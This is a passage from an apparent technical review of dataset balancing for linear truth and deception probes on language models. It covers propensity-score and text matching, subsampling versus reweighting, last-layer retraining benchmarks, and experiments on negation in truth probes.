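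These limits come from studies that estimate treatment effects and usually adjust for remaining differences by regression, so they are less reassuring for a probe. If a covariate is normally distributed with equal variance in both classes, predicting the label from it alone gives an AUROC of Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 0.57 for a *d* of 0.25 and 0.53 for a *d* of 0.1. But together, twenty independent covariates with a *d* of 0.1 each give an AUROC of 0.62, the same as one covariate with a *d* of 0.45.

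The standardized mean difference also misses differences in the shape of a distribution. Suppose half the true statements have 8 tokens and half have 12, while 80% of the false ones have 9 tokens and 20% have 14. Both classes have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, so the dataset passes both checks, yet length alone identifies every label. Comparing the share of each label in every length bin would reveal the problem, as would plotting the quantiles of one class against those of the other.

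Researchers sometimes check balance by testing whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Stuart advises against this because significance depends on sample size. Discarding examples at random makes a difference less significant without making the groups more alike.

### The dispute over propensity scores

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that propensity-score matching often increases the imbalance it is meant to reduce. People with equal propensity scores may have quite different covariates, so matching on the score can only imitate a completely randomized experiment, in which a coin flip decides who receives the treatment and the treated and control groups can differ by chance. It cannot imitate a fully blocked experiment, in which researchers group people with identical covariates and randomize within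 each group, leaving no imbalance in those covariates.

"Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching" simulated 1,000 datasets, each containing 25 closely matched pairs, 50 people from a randomized experiment, and 50 untreated people unlike anyone in the treated group. It then removed the worst matches one by one, using either propensity scores or Mahalanobis distance, which compares the covariates themselves after adjusting for their variances and correlations. Both methods removed the 50 dissimilar people first. Mahalanobis matching then removed the people in the randomized experiment before those in the matched pairs, but propensity-score matching removed people from both groups in no clear order.

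Once the scores are about equal, removing more data is effectively random, and King and Nielsen show that random removal makes imbalance worse. In their simplest example, each group has a man and a woman, and dropping one person at random from each group leaves a man compared with a woman half the time. Of the 230 articles they read that applied the method to real data, only 6% repeatedly checked balance and revised the matching.

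Several replies question how the problem was measured. *Propensity Score Matching* (2024) points out that people with identical scores typically still differ in their covariates, so a measure based on distances within pairs will count those differences as imbalance. It also questions the assumption that researchers try many models and report the most favorable estimate. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (2019) identifies a separate problem that arises when researchers use each control only once. According to the paper, matching on the covariates themselves would make this problem worse, because the propensity score is the coarsest score that balances them.

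Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, argues that differences between people with equal propensity scores are random and cancel as the number of pairs grows, while differences within the bins of coarsened exact matching are systematic and do not. Wan simulated 5,000 people at a time, about 30% of them treated, with up to seven covariates in the main simulations. Without further adjustment, propensity-score matching gave less biased estimates than coarsened exact matching. The imbalance after coarsened exact matching did not approach zero as the sample grew from 2,500 to 12,500.

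With seven covariates, a standard rule for choosing bins gives 14 per covariate, or more than 100 million possible strata for 5,000 people. Coarsened matching then discarded so much data that its estimates became unstable. Using only three bins per covariate kept more people but left larger differences within the bins. With three bins, coarsened matching did slightly better than propensity scores if the regression that followed had the right form, and worse if it did not.

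Wan's simulations of propensity-score matching used a correctly specified model, and Wan notes that earlier work found the method more biased than coarsened matching when the model was wrong. The 400-statement dataset shows how easily the model can be wrong for text. King and Nielsen's concern about the sample at hand is also more relevant to probes than to treatment effects, because chance differences may cancel over many studies, but a researcher usually trains a probe on one dataset. With 100 statements per class, chance alone produces a standardized difference above 0.1 in a given covariate about half the time.

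Most probing datasets have a few categorical nuisance variables plus length. For these datasets, matching exactly on the categories and within narrow bins of length avoids both problems reasonably well. Propensity scores are more useful when there are many nuisance variables, and a researcher can still match exactly on topic and polarity first, then use the score within those groups.

### Matching whole texts

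A researcher may also want to control for aspects of a text that no short list of variables captures, such as the particular story a news article covers. Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen developed topical inverse regression matching for this purpose in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (2020). In one study, they examined how censorship affects social media users in China, so they needed censored and uncensored users who had written similar posts.

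Their method first fits a topic model, which describes each document by the share of its words that belong to each topic. The model also allows a topic's vocabulary to differ between treated and untreated documents. The method then uses the words to estimate each document's propensity score, and applies coarsened exact matching to the topic shares and the score together. It uses both because matching on topic shares alone might pair a post about a protest march with one about a holiday parade, while matching on the propensity score alone might pair a post about protests with one about pornography, since censors are equally likely to remove either. The researchers could then read the matched pairs to see whether they made sense. They found that censored users were more likely to be censored again but did not post less.

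In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019) compared 130 matching methods, each combining one of 26 ways to represent a text with one of five distance measures. They applied each method to 1,796 articles from Fox News and 1,565 from CNN. People then rated 505 of the matched pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event), and the team used these ratings to estimate the average quality of each method's matches. The table shows three of the methods. The first two are versions of topical inverse regression matching.

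| Method | Pairs found | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 topics and propensity score, 2 bins each | 1,605 | 1.41 |
| 30 topics and propensity score, 3 bins each | 50 | 5.69 |
| Word counts with more weight on rare words, cosine distance | 582 | 7.06 |

Coarsened matching gave either many poor pairs or, in a stricter version, a few better ones. Matching on word counts gave better pairs than both versions, and more than ten times as many as the stricter one. Names and other rare words identify a news story very well, so this ranking may not hold for other kinds of similarity. In later work on hospital patients, Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues (*Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, 2023) also found word counts better suited to their task than embeddings.

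The first study also trained a model to predict people's ratings from the 104 distance measures that gave continuous values. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with ratings of 472 new pairs. A researcher could therefore rate a few hundred pairs by hand and estimate the quality of thousands more, at least for similar texts.

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) reviewed this literature in *Text and Causal Inference* and described two obstacles that apply directly to probing. Overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of covariates grows, so a text described in enough detail may have no match. A single dimension of an embedding also usually has no clear meaning, so it is unclear how to interpret a standardized mean difference in that dimension. They warn against adjusting for all the available text without having people check the results.

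*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated Reddit users based on people who had often posted about delusions and similar experiences with simulated users based on people who had not. It uses 459 covariates to match the two groups: the number of posts, 74 measures of language use and the 384 dimensions of a sentence embedding. The researchers tried between 3 and 10 propensity-score strata, chose 7 because that gave the best balance, and dropped one with too few controls. The average absolute standardized difference fell from 0.30 to 0.10.

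That is a clear improvement, but an average over 459 covariates can be low even when a few of the differences are large. Small differences can also add up. If every difference were exactly 0.10 and the covariates were independent and normally distributed, all of them together would distinguish the groups with an AUROC of about 0.94. This figure is only an illustration, because the dimensions of an embedding are not independent. The researchers could find the real figure by training a classifier to predict the group from all the covariates in the matched data.

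### Matching away the property

The property being probed usually appears in the text to be matched, which isn't true of the treatment in most matching studies. Roberts and colleagues match on text written before the treatment, and they advise against using their method when the text is a result of the treatment. An embedding of a harmful request encodes its harmfulness along with its topic, so the closest harmless request in the embedding space will tend to be one that also seems harmful.

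Matching on embeddings can leave a dataset made up mostly of pairs with a labeling error. Suppose annotators label 200 posts harmful and 200 harmless, with 10 wrong labels in each group, and the embedding separates harmful from harmless posts so well that a tight caliper never pairs one with the other. The only matches left are 20 pairs in which one label is wrong and both posts are really harmful or both are really harmless. A probe trained on these pairs would learn nothing about harm, even though the balance statistics look excellent.

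A looser caliper produces a similar but weaker effect, because the method still tends to select borderline cases. Some borderline cases are useful in training, but a dataset made up only of them may have little variation in the property. Matching on the activations of the model under study is especially risky, because the probe has to separate those same vectors.

Shimgekar and colleagues used the same embedding model for matching and for measuring delusion-related language, yet the difference between the groups was larger with matching than without it. They matched on users' past posts and measured language in later simulated conversations. A probing dataset has no such separation in time between the text used for matching and the text being measured.

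The safest option is to match on an explicit list of nuisance variables instead of embeddings. If that is too coarse, the researcher can match on a representation of the text that excludes the probed property as far as possible. When Mozer and colleagues studied political bias in the news, they matched articles on nouns and verbs only, because other words might reveal which party an article favored. A researcher should also read a sample of matched pairs to check that the two texts in each pair share a topic and still differ in the property.

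### Building a probing dataset

These methods suggest the following procedure for a dataset with a few known nuisance variables.

1. List the variables. Include anything that might predict the label and that the probe should ignore, and leave out consequences of the label, such as the extra length of elaborate lies. Measure length with the tokenizer of the model under study.

2. Check overlap. Count the examples of each label in every combination of the categorical variables. If all the negated history statements are false, no matching or weighting method can separate negation from falsehood in history. The researcher has to write true negated ones or exclude that combination and limit the probe's claimed scope.

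3. Divide length into bins. Start with about five bins that hold similar numbers of examples, and split the top bin if it covers a wide range. If many cells are nearly empty, collect more data or merge bins, and then rely on closer matching within them.

4. Match within each stratum. If a stratum has 14 true and 22 false statements, keep all the true ones and the 14 false ones that match them best in length. Doing this everywhere gives joint balance. To remove interactions with polarity as well, make half of each class affirmative by dropping or weighting whole strata. If the dataset is to be fully crossed, the smallest cell determines its size.

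5. Check joint balance. Compare the distribution of length for the two labels, overall and within strata. Then train a flexible classifier, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the label from the exact nuisance values alone. Its AUROC on held-out examples should be close to 0.5. The training and held-out parts of this check must each be balanced, since otherwise a surplus of one label in the first part means a shortage in the second, which can push the result below 0.5. Repeat the check with variables that weren't on the list, such as punctuation or common words, and go back to the matching step if any of them predicts the label.

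6. Split the data within strata. A random split of a balanced dataset can be unbalanced. If a stratum has 40 true and 40 false statements and the researcher draws 16 of them at random for testing, the test set will contain 10 or more of one label about 40% of the time. Drawing 8 of each label avoids this. All versions of the same claim, including its negation, should go into the same part, because otherwise the test includes claims the probe has already seen. The researcher therefore has to assign whole groups of related statements to each part, and then repeat the balance check on the training, validation and test sets separately.

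## Experiments comparing subsampling and reweighting

After deciding which variables to balance, a researcher can either discard examples from the large cells (subsampling) or keep every example and give those in small cells more weight in the loss (reweighting).

Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 statements. Topic A has 900 true and 100 false statements, and topic B has 300 true and 700 false, so guessing from the topic alone gives 80% accuracy. The table shows three ways to make truth independent of topic, with true statements listed first. The last column gives the typical length of the noise in the difference in means, assuming 5,120 dimensions with a noise standard deviation of 1 in each.

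| | Topic A | Topic B | Effective sample size | Noise in difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 900 / 100 | 300 / 700 | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Matching within topics | 100 / 100 | 300 / 300 | 800 | 5.1 |
| Equal cells | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 400 | 7.2 |
| Reweighting (weighted counts) | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 | 1,167 | 4.5 |

The weights come from the earlier formula for joint balance, *P*(*y*)*P*(*z*)/*P*(*y*, *z*). Each true statement about topic A gets a weight of 0.67 and each false one a weight of 4, while the weights for topic B are 2 and 0.57. If example *i* has weight *a*ᵢ, the effective sample size is

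(Σ *a*ᵢ)² / Σ *a*ᵢ²,

which here is 2,000²/3,429, or about 1,167. This is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. It describes the dataset as a whole, so it can hide a very small cell. The 100 false statements about topic A supply a fifth of the total weight, and no weighting can add information about false statements on that topic.

For a difference-in-means probe, reweighting is better than cutting all the cells to the same size. Both methods give each topic half the weight within each class, so they estimate the same direction, but reweighting averages over more statements. Matching within topics keeps twice as many statements as equalizing the cells, but three-quarters of them are about topic B, so the estimated direction also contains part of any interaction between topic and truth.

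A researcher can recover most of the discarded information by training probes on several random balanced subsets and averaging them. For the difference in means, a single subset gives more noise variance than reweighting, and averaging over ten subsets removes 90% of this excess.

Another compromise is to balance the data partially by taking the square root of each weight. This raises the effective sample size to 1,783, but topic A's share of the true statements still exceeds its share of the false ones by 36 percentage points, down from 62.5 in the original data. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual weights ignore this trade-off between bias and variance. They optimized the weights together with the model, which significantly improved results when they retrained the last layer of a network.

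### Why weights can lose their effect

Logistic regression may ignore the weights altogether if the data are separable, as 2,000 statements almost always are in 5,120 dimensions. Let *c* be the length of the probe's coefficient vector and *m*ᵢ the distance of example *i* from the boundary. When the probe classifies an example correctly and with confidence, the weighted loss is about

*a*ᵢ e^(−*cm*ᵢ) = e^(−*c*(*m*ᵢ − ln(*a*ᵢ)/*c*)).

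A weight of *a*ᵢ therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(*a*ᵢ)/*c*. Without regularization, the loss keeps falling as *c* grows, so training keeps increasing *c* and this shift shrinks towards zero. The boundary approaches the maximum-margin solution, whatever the weights. Subsampling can still change the boundary, because a discarded example no longer limits the margin.

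In the example above, the largest weight is seven times the smallest, which is equivalent to a difference of ln 7, or about 1.9, in the probe's score. That difference is large if typical scores are around 2 but small if they are around 20.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared length of the coefficient vector to the loss, keeps *c* finite. A very strong penalty gives a direction close to the weighted difference in means, and a very weak one gives the maximum-margin direction, so the strength of the penalty determines how much the weights matter. Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights, because gradient descent from zero starts roughly along the weighted difference in means. A difference-in-means probe always reflects the weights in full.

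Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed weights losing their effect in neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 photographs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the two. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weights but different random starts agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which makes agreement more likely.)

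They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to detect paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while fine-tuning BERT typically takes three or four. An L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Discarding examples of one class did change the networks' predictions, and reweighting did not reverse that change.

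Later work supports the main result. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained it formally in terms of margins. A smaller replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect of weighting faded on both synthetic data and photographs. An L2 penalty made little difference there on separable data after 10,000 passes, so a penalty can be too weak to help. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) mentions another remedy, the vector-scaling loss, which can multiply each class's scores by a different factor. Unlike ln(*a*ᵢ)/*c*, this factor does not shrink as *c* grows.

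However, training can take a very long time to reach the maximum-margin solution. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained linear layers without a penalty for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layers still had not converged to it. In the worst case, the remaining distance after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to ln ln *t*/ln *t*, which is still 0.19 after a million steps. Reweighting can therefore keep some of its effect in ordinary training, even on separable data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training. A solver that runs to full convergence with a very weak penalty is more likely to lose the effect.

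### Discarding most of the data

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that reweighting can fail badly in models large enough to fit every training example. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair correlates with gender. The best small CelebA network had an error of 25.6% in its worst cell. Large networks fitted the training images perfectly but had a worst-cell error of over 60%.

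Their Waterbirds experiment resembled probing because they fitted logistic regression to random nonlinear features computed from a frozen image network. The worst-cell error was 26.6% with 90 of these features and at least 42.4% with enough features to fit the training data perfectly.

Subsampling reversed the trend, so larger models did better. A large network trained on CelebA with equal-sized cells used only 3.4% of the data, yet its worst-cell error was 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as that of the best small network with reweighting.

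Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples that a classifier has to memorize using the noise specific to each one. In the 2,000-statement dataset, a probe that uses topic has to memorize the 400 exceptions. If the truth direction misclassifies a quarter of the statements, a probe that uses truth has to memorize 500, so using topic requires less memorization. After subsampling to equal cells, a probe that uses topic has to memorize 200 of the remaining 400 statements, while one that uses truth has to memorize only 100. Reweighting changes none of these counts. A maximum-margin probe can combine both features, so the counts only indicate which one it favors.

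They also proved that, with many noise dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier can have a worst-cell error of at least two-thirds, even though reweighting without those dimensions gives an error below a quarter. The proof applies only when the confound agrees with the label in at least 99.95% of the examples, so it doesn't show that such failures are typical. In simulations with 90% agreement, the worst-cell error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for large ones. Larger models did worse only when the confound agreed with the label often enough and was less noisy than the feature that defined the label.

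*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason to subsample. The maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and larger samples contain more extreme ones. On average, the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the highest of 100. So if two classes separated along one dimension have 1,000 and 100 examples, the boundary is about 0.37 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Subsampling to equal sizes avoids this shift, but has no such benefit for uniform distributions, which have no tails.

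### Simple balancing and specialized methods

Careful tuning can close most of the gap between subsampling and reweighting. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset. They used CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. They also tested group DRO, a specialized method that keeps shifting weight during training towards the cells with the highest loss.

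The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many percentage points the average fell when the researchers allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Reweighting cells | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
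| Subsampling cells | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

Subsampling and reweighting were about equally accurate with good settings. But reweighting depended on regularization and early stopping, as expected from the separability argument, while subsampling hardly did. Finding good settings also required validation data with known cells. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.2 points for reweighting and 10.4 for subsampling.

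Reweighting with early stopping is partly a form of subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues implemented reweighting by drawing examples from small cells more often, so a short run leaves many examples in large cells unused. They calculated that their best reweighted CelebA model was trained on only 44% of the majority examples.

Group DRO's higher average comes mostly from MultiNLI. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain the negation words that act as the confound, and equalizing the six cells leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing so much data to strict balancing cancels the benefit of removing a fairly rare confound. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for classifiers that face a changing mix of data sources, still cites the finding that both simple methods are competitive on common benchmarks.

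### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) ran experiments closer to probing in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on confounded data, froze everything except the last layer, and replaced that layer with a logistic regression trained on held-out data with equal cells. This amounts to fitting a linear probe to the network's final activations. For Waterbirds, the smallest held-out cell contained 133 images, so a balanced subset had 532, fewer than the 2,048 activations the network produced per image. They used an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to zero, and averaged the coefficients over ten random balanced subsets.

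Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. The CelebA gain looks especially large because the initial accuracy was low. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with ordinary training, after choosing settings that suited the worst group.

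The networks had evidently learned useful features for the label even though their original last layers relied on the confound. In one experiment, every bird in the training data appeared on its usual background. The trained network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the background was plain gray. Pretraining, which Schrouff and colleagues had suspected was the reason, did not entirely explain this ability. Networks without pretraining also learned useful features in most tests that combined two small pictures in one image. The exception was a task in which a simple handwritten digit always agreed with the label and the other picture showed a car or truck.

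Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, argue that retraining the last layer does not remove every trace of a confound. In their training photographs of skin lesions, 46% of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones had a colored patch on the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Maps of individual units showed that some responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. The retrained layer still used such units.

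The maps are weak evidence of reliance on patches, because a weighted sum of several mixed units can cancel the effect of a patch. Le and colleagues also note that the maps may be inaccurate. To fill the empty cell, they pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions. After retraining, accuracy on benign lesions was 95.8% with patches and 77.7% without, and accuracy on malignant lesions was 98.6% with patches and 85.8% without. A classifier that treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion would have done worse on malignant lesions with patches. The retrained classifier may instead have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones, which perfectly identified the label of images with patches in the balanced data. A researcher who writes new statements to fill an empty cell in a probing dataset can introduce the same kind of confound.

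### Retraining with fewer annotations

Making the cells equal requires knowing the nuisance value of every example. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested how much of the benefit remains without this information. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after retraining on different held-out data.

| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
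|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Equal classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 64.7 | 80.4 |
| Equal cells | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 | 81.8 |

Averaged over the four datasets, balancing only the classes gave 94% of the accuracy that balancing the cells gave. The Waterbirds result is less informative than the others because the held-out images already had equal numbers of both backgrounds within each species. On the other datasets, some of the gain from balancing classes probably comes from a change in the classifier's threshold. The worst cell is often in the rarer class, and balancing the classes makes the classifier predict that class more often, whether or not it still uses the confound. A threshold change would not improve a probe's AUROC.

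Even a few counterexamples were useful. The team started with equal cells and replaced some of the worst-group examples with others from the same class, keeping the dataset the same size. With only a quarter of the worst-group examples left (for CelebA, 23 blond men among 368 images), retraining still achieved 67% of the full improvement on average, though part of this came from the equal classes.

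The team also looked for counterexamples without knowing the cells. They compared the final network with a copy from earlier in training and selected the held-out examples on which the two disagreed most. Fine-tuning the last layer on this selection gave 83.9% on CelebA and required class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data. They still used a small validation set with known cells to choose the settings.

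Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out data seem as unbalanced as the training data. The slow convergence they observed made it unlikely that the new layer benefits from moving towards the maximum-margin solution, as they had first suspected. They then varied the size of the small cells from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, in both the training and the held-out data, keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. Earlier methods that seemed to succeed without known cells had generally improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the network got wrong. MultiNLI was again an exception, as its worst-group accuracy fell when the cells approached equal size.

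### When balancing the classes does harm

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that balancing only the classes can fail in different ways. On CelebA and CivilComments, networks trained with extra weight on the smaller class, or with more frequent sampling from it, lost worst-group accuracy over long training runs and ended up no better than networks trained without balancing. The researchers believe these networks overfitted the smallest group in the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, because its few examples had so much influence.

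Subsampling the larger class reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds because it left too few landbirds on water. The class contains 3,498 landbirds on land but only 184 on water, and cutting it to the size of the smaller class leaves about 56 on water. Removing only part of the larger class and then drawing more often from the smaller one did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

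These experiments trained whole networks. Hill and colleagues did not see the same instability when they retrained only the last layer, and they attribute this to the fixed features. Probes also use fixed features, so they may avoid the collapse, but subsampling by class will still lose small cells.

### Balancing data from different hospitals

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested balancing as a remedy for confounds that arise naturally when researchers combine data sources. They trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from four hospital collections. For each of 108 combinations of a disease and two hospitals, they compared training on data from one hospital with training on data from both, and always tested on both. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations.

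The likely cause was that disease rates differed between hospitals, so the hospital predicted the disease. Linear classifiers could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the networks' activations. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose on examples where the hospital predicted the correct label and fell on the rest, as it would if the network had learned to predict the disease from the hospital.

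The team then discarded examples, usually healthy ones, from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates were equal. This improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 cases, but only 33 of those 45 did better than training on one hospital. In the other 61 cases, where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing hurt performance in 26. Part of the harm came from having less data. When the researchers kept the dataset size constant, the share of all cases that balancing hurt fell from about a quarter to 16%. Balancing helped most when the disease rates were very different.

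Worst-group accuracy may overstate the benefit of balancing. Many of the diseases were rare, and the networks often missed them. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia, for example, was only 0.16. Discarding healthy cases or balancing the classes can raise this figure just by shifting the decision threshold. Comparing AUROC within each hospital would show whether balancing had also improved the ranking of cases.

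### What carries over to language-model probes

The separability argument applies to any linear classifier on fixed activations, including a probe on a language model. The advantage of reweighting for the difference in means also applies in this setting. But the accuracies above come from image networks and from BERT models trained as classifiers. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that retraining the last layer could extend the benefits of balancing to large language models, but they did not test this.

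Reweighting may compare less favorably with subsampling for truth or deception probes. In most of the last-layer experiments, the frozen network had already been trained to predict the label, which strengthens the relevant features. A language model usually hasn't been trained to predict the probe's label, and in the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B described earlier, lying was one of the weakest features tested. Sagawa and colleagues saw reweighting fail when the target feature was weak and the confound was strong.

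But probing datasets are also much smaller than these benchmarks. Keeping 3.4% of CelebA still leaves more than 5,000 images, while keeping the same share of 2,000 statements would leave 68. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) notes that classical theory is inaccurate when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples, so classical theory offers little help in choosing between subsampling and reweighting.

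A researcher can check whether the weights matter by fitting a logistic probe with and without them and measuring the cosine similarity of the two directions. If the similarity is close to 1 and the reweighted probe still uses the confound on balanced test data, the weights have too little effect. The researcher can then strengthen the penalty, choosing its value by worst-group accuracy on validation data, or average several probes trained on different balanced subsets.

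## Experiments on polarity

Researchers have studied polarity more closely than any other nuisance variable in truth probes. Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth and changes little else, so it is a good test of whether a probe has learned truth or something correlated with it. As derived earlier, a difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t + i, the sum of the truth direction and the interaction, and it fails on negated statements if i is at least as long as t. The length of i in real models has to be measured experimentally.

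### Probes trained without negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe on Meta's open model LLaMA 30B. The probe was a small neural network trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts. Few of these statements contained a negation. In the first test, they left one topic out of training, then tested the probe on that topic's statements and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." In the second test, they added that topic's affirmative statements to the training set, along with negated statements about a different topic.

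The table gives accuracy in percent at three of the model's 60 layers. About half of the negated statements are true.

| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, affirmative | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Science, negated (first test) | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Science, negated (second test) | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Companies, negated (first test) | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
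| Companies, negated (second test) | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

In the first test, five of the six results on negated statements were below chance. Results in the second test were better but still far below those for affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more generally.

The second test is weak evidence against balancing, for two reasons. First, for the science statements, the researchers added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so only about 3% of the training set was negated. A difference-in-means probe trained on that mixture would keep 93% of the i component. Second, the training set contained the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label. A probe that had memorized "The earth orbits the sun" as true would tend to classify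 its negation as true too. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and others on those statements plus their negations. Adding the negations improved average accuracy on other datasets, mainly because the probes did better on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, a topic that was not in the training data. The combined dataset was also twice as large, but size alone would not explain why most of the gain was on negated statements.

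Probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" did better on other datasets than probes trained only on the first form, even though neither form contains the word "not". On the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, the probes trained on both forms classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements correctly with each of three fitting methods. One exception to the general pattern was the difference-in-means probe trained on city statements and their negations, which did poorly on the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

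They suggest that the model represents a feature such as "close association", which links Paris with France. Such a feature correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones, so its effects cancel when a probe trains on both. In the earlier notation, this is the interaction *yz*, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" because the underlying claim is correct in both. The direction i therefore encodes whether the underlying claim is correct, and t encodes whether the whole statement is true.

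The correlation between a statement's probability and its truth also changes sign with negation. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to city statements correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. For the Spanish statements, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. To check whether truth probes merely detect plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual passages. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so plausibility can't account for everything the truth probes detected.

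The relation between t and i also explains a pattern across layers. Affirmative statements separate into true and false along t + i, and negated ones along t − i. If t and i are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these two axes is

(|t|² − |i|²) / (|t|² + |i|²).

The axes point in nearly opposite directions when i is much longer than t, are perpendicular when the two are equally long, and point in nearly the same direction when t is much longer than i. Marks and Tegmark saw these three arrangements in that order from the early to the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

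They also tested whether the probe directions affect the model's answers. They gave the model two labeled examples and then a new Spanish statement to label as true or false. They added the probe direction to the model's activations while it processed false statements and subtracted it while it processed true ones. An effect of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true statements, or labeled true statements as false with the confidence it normally has for false ones. The table gives the results for difference-in-means probes.

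| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

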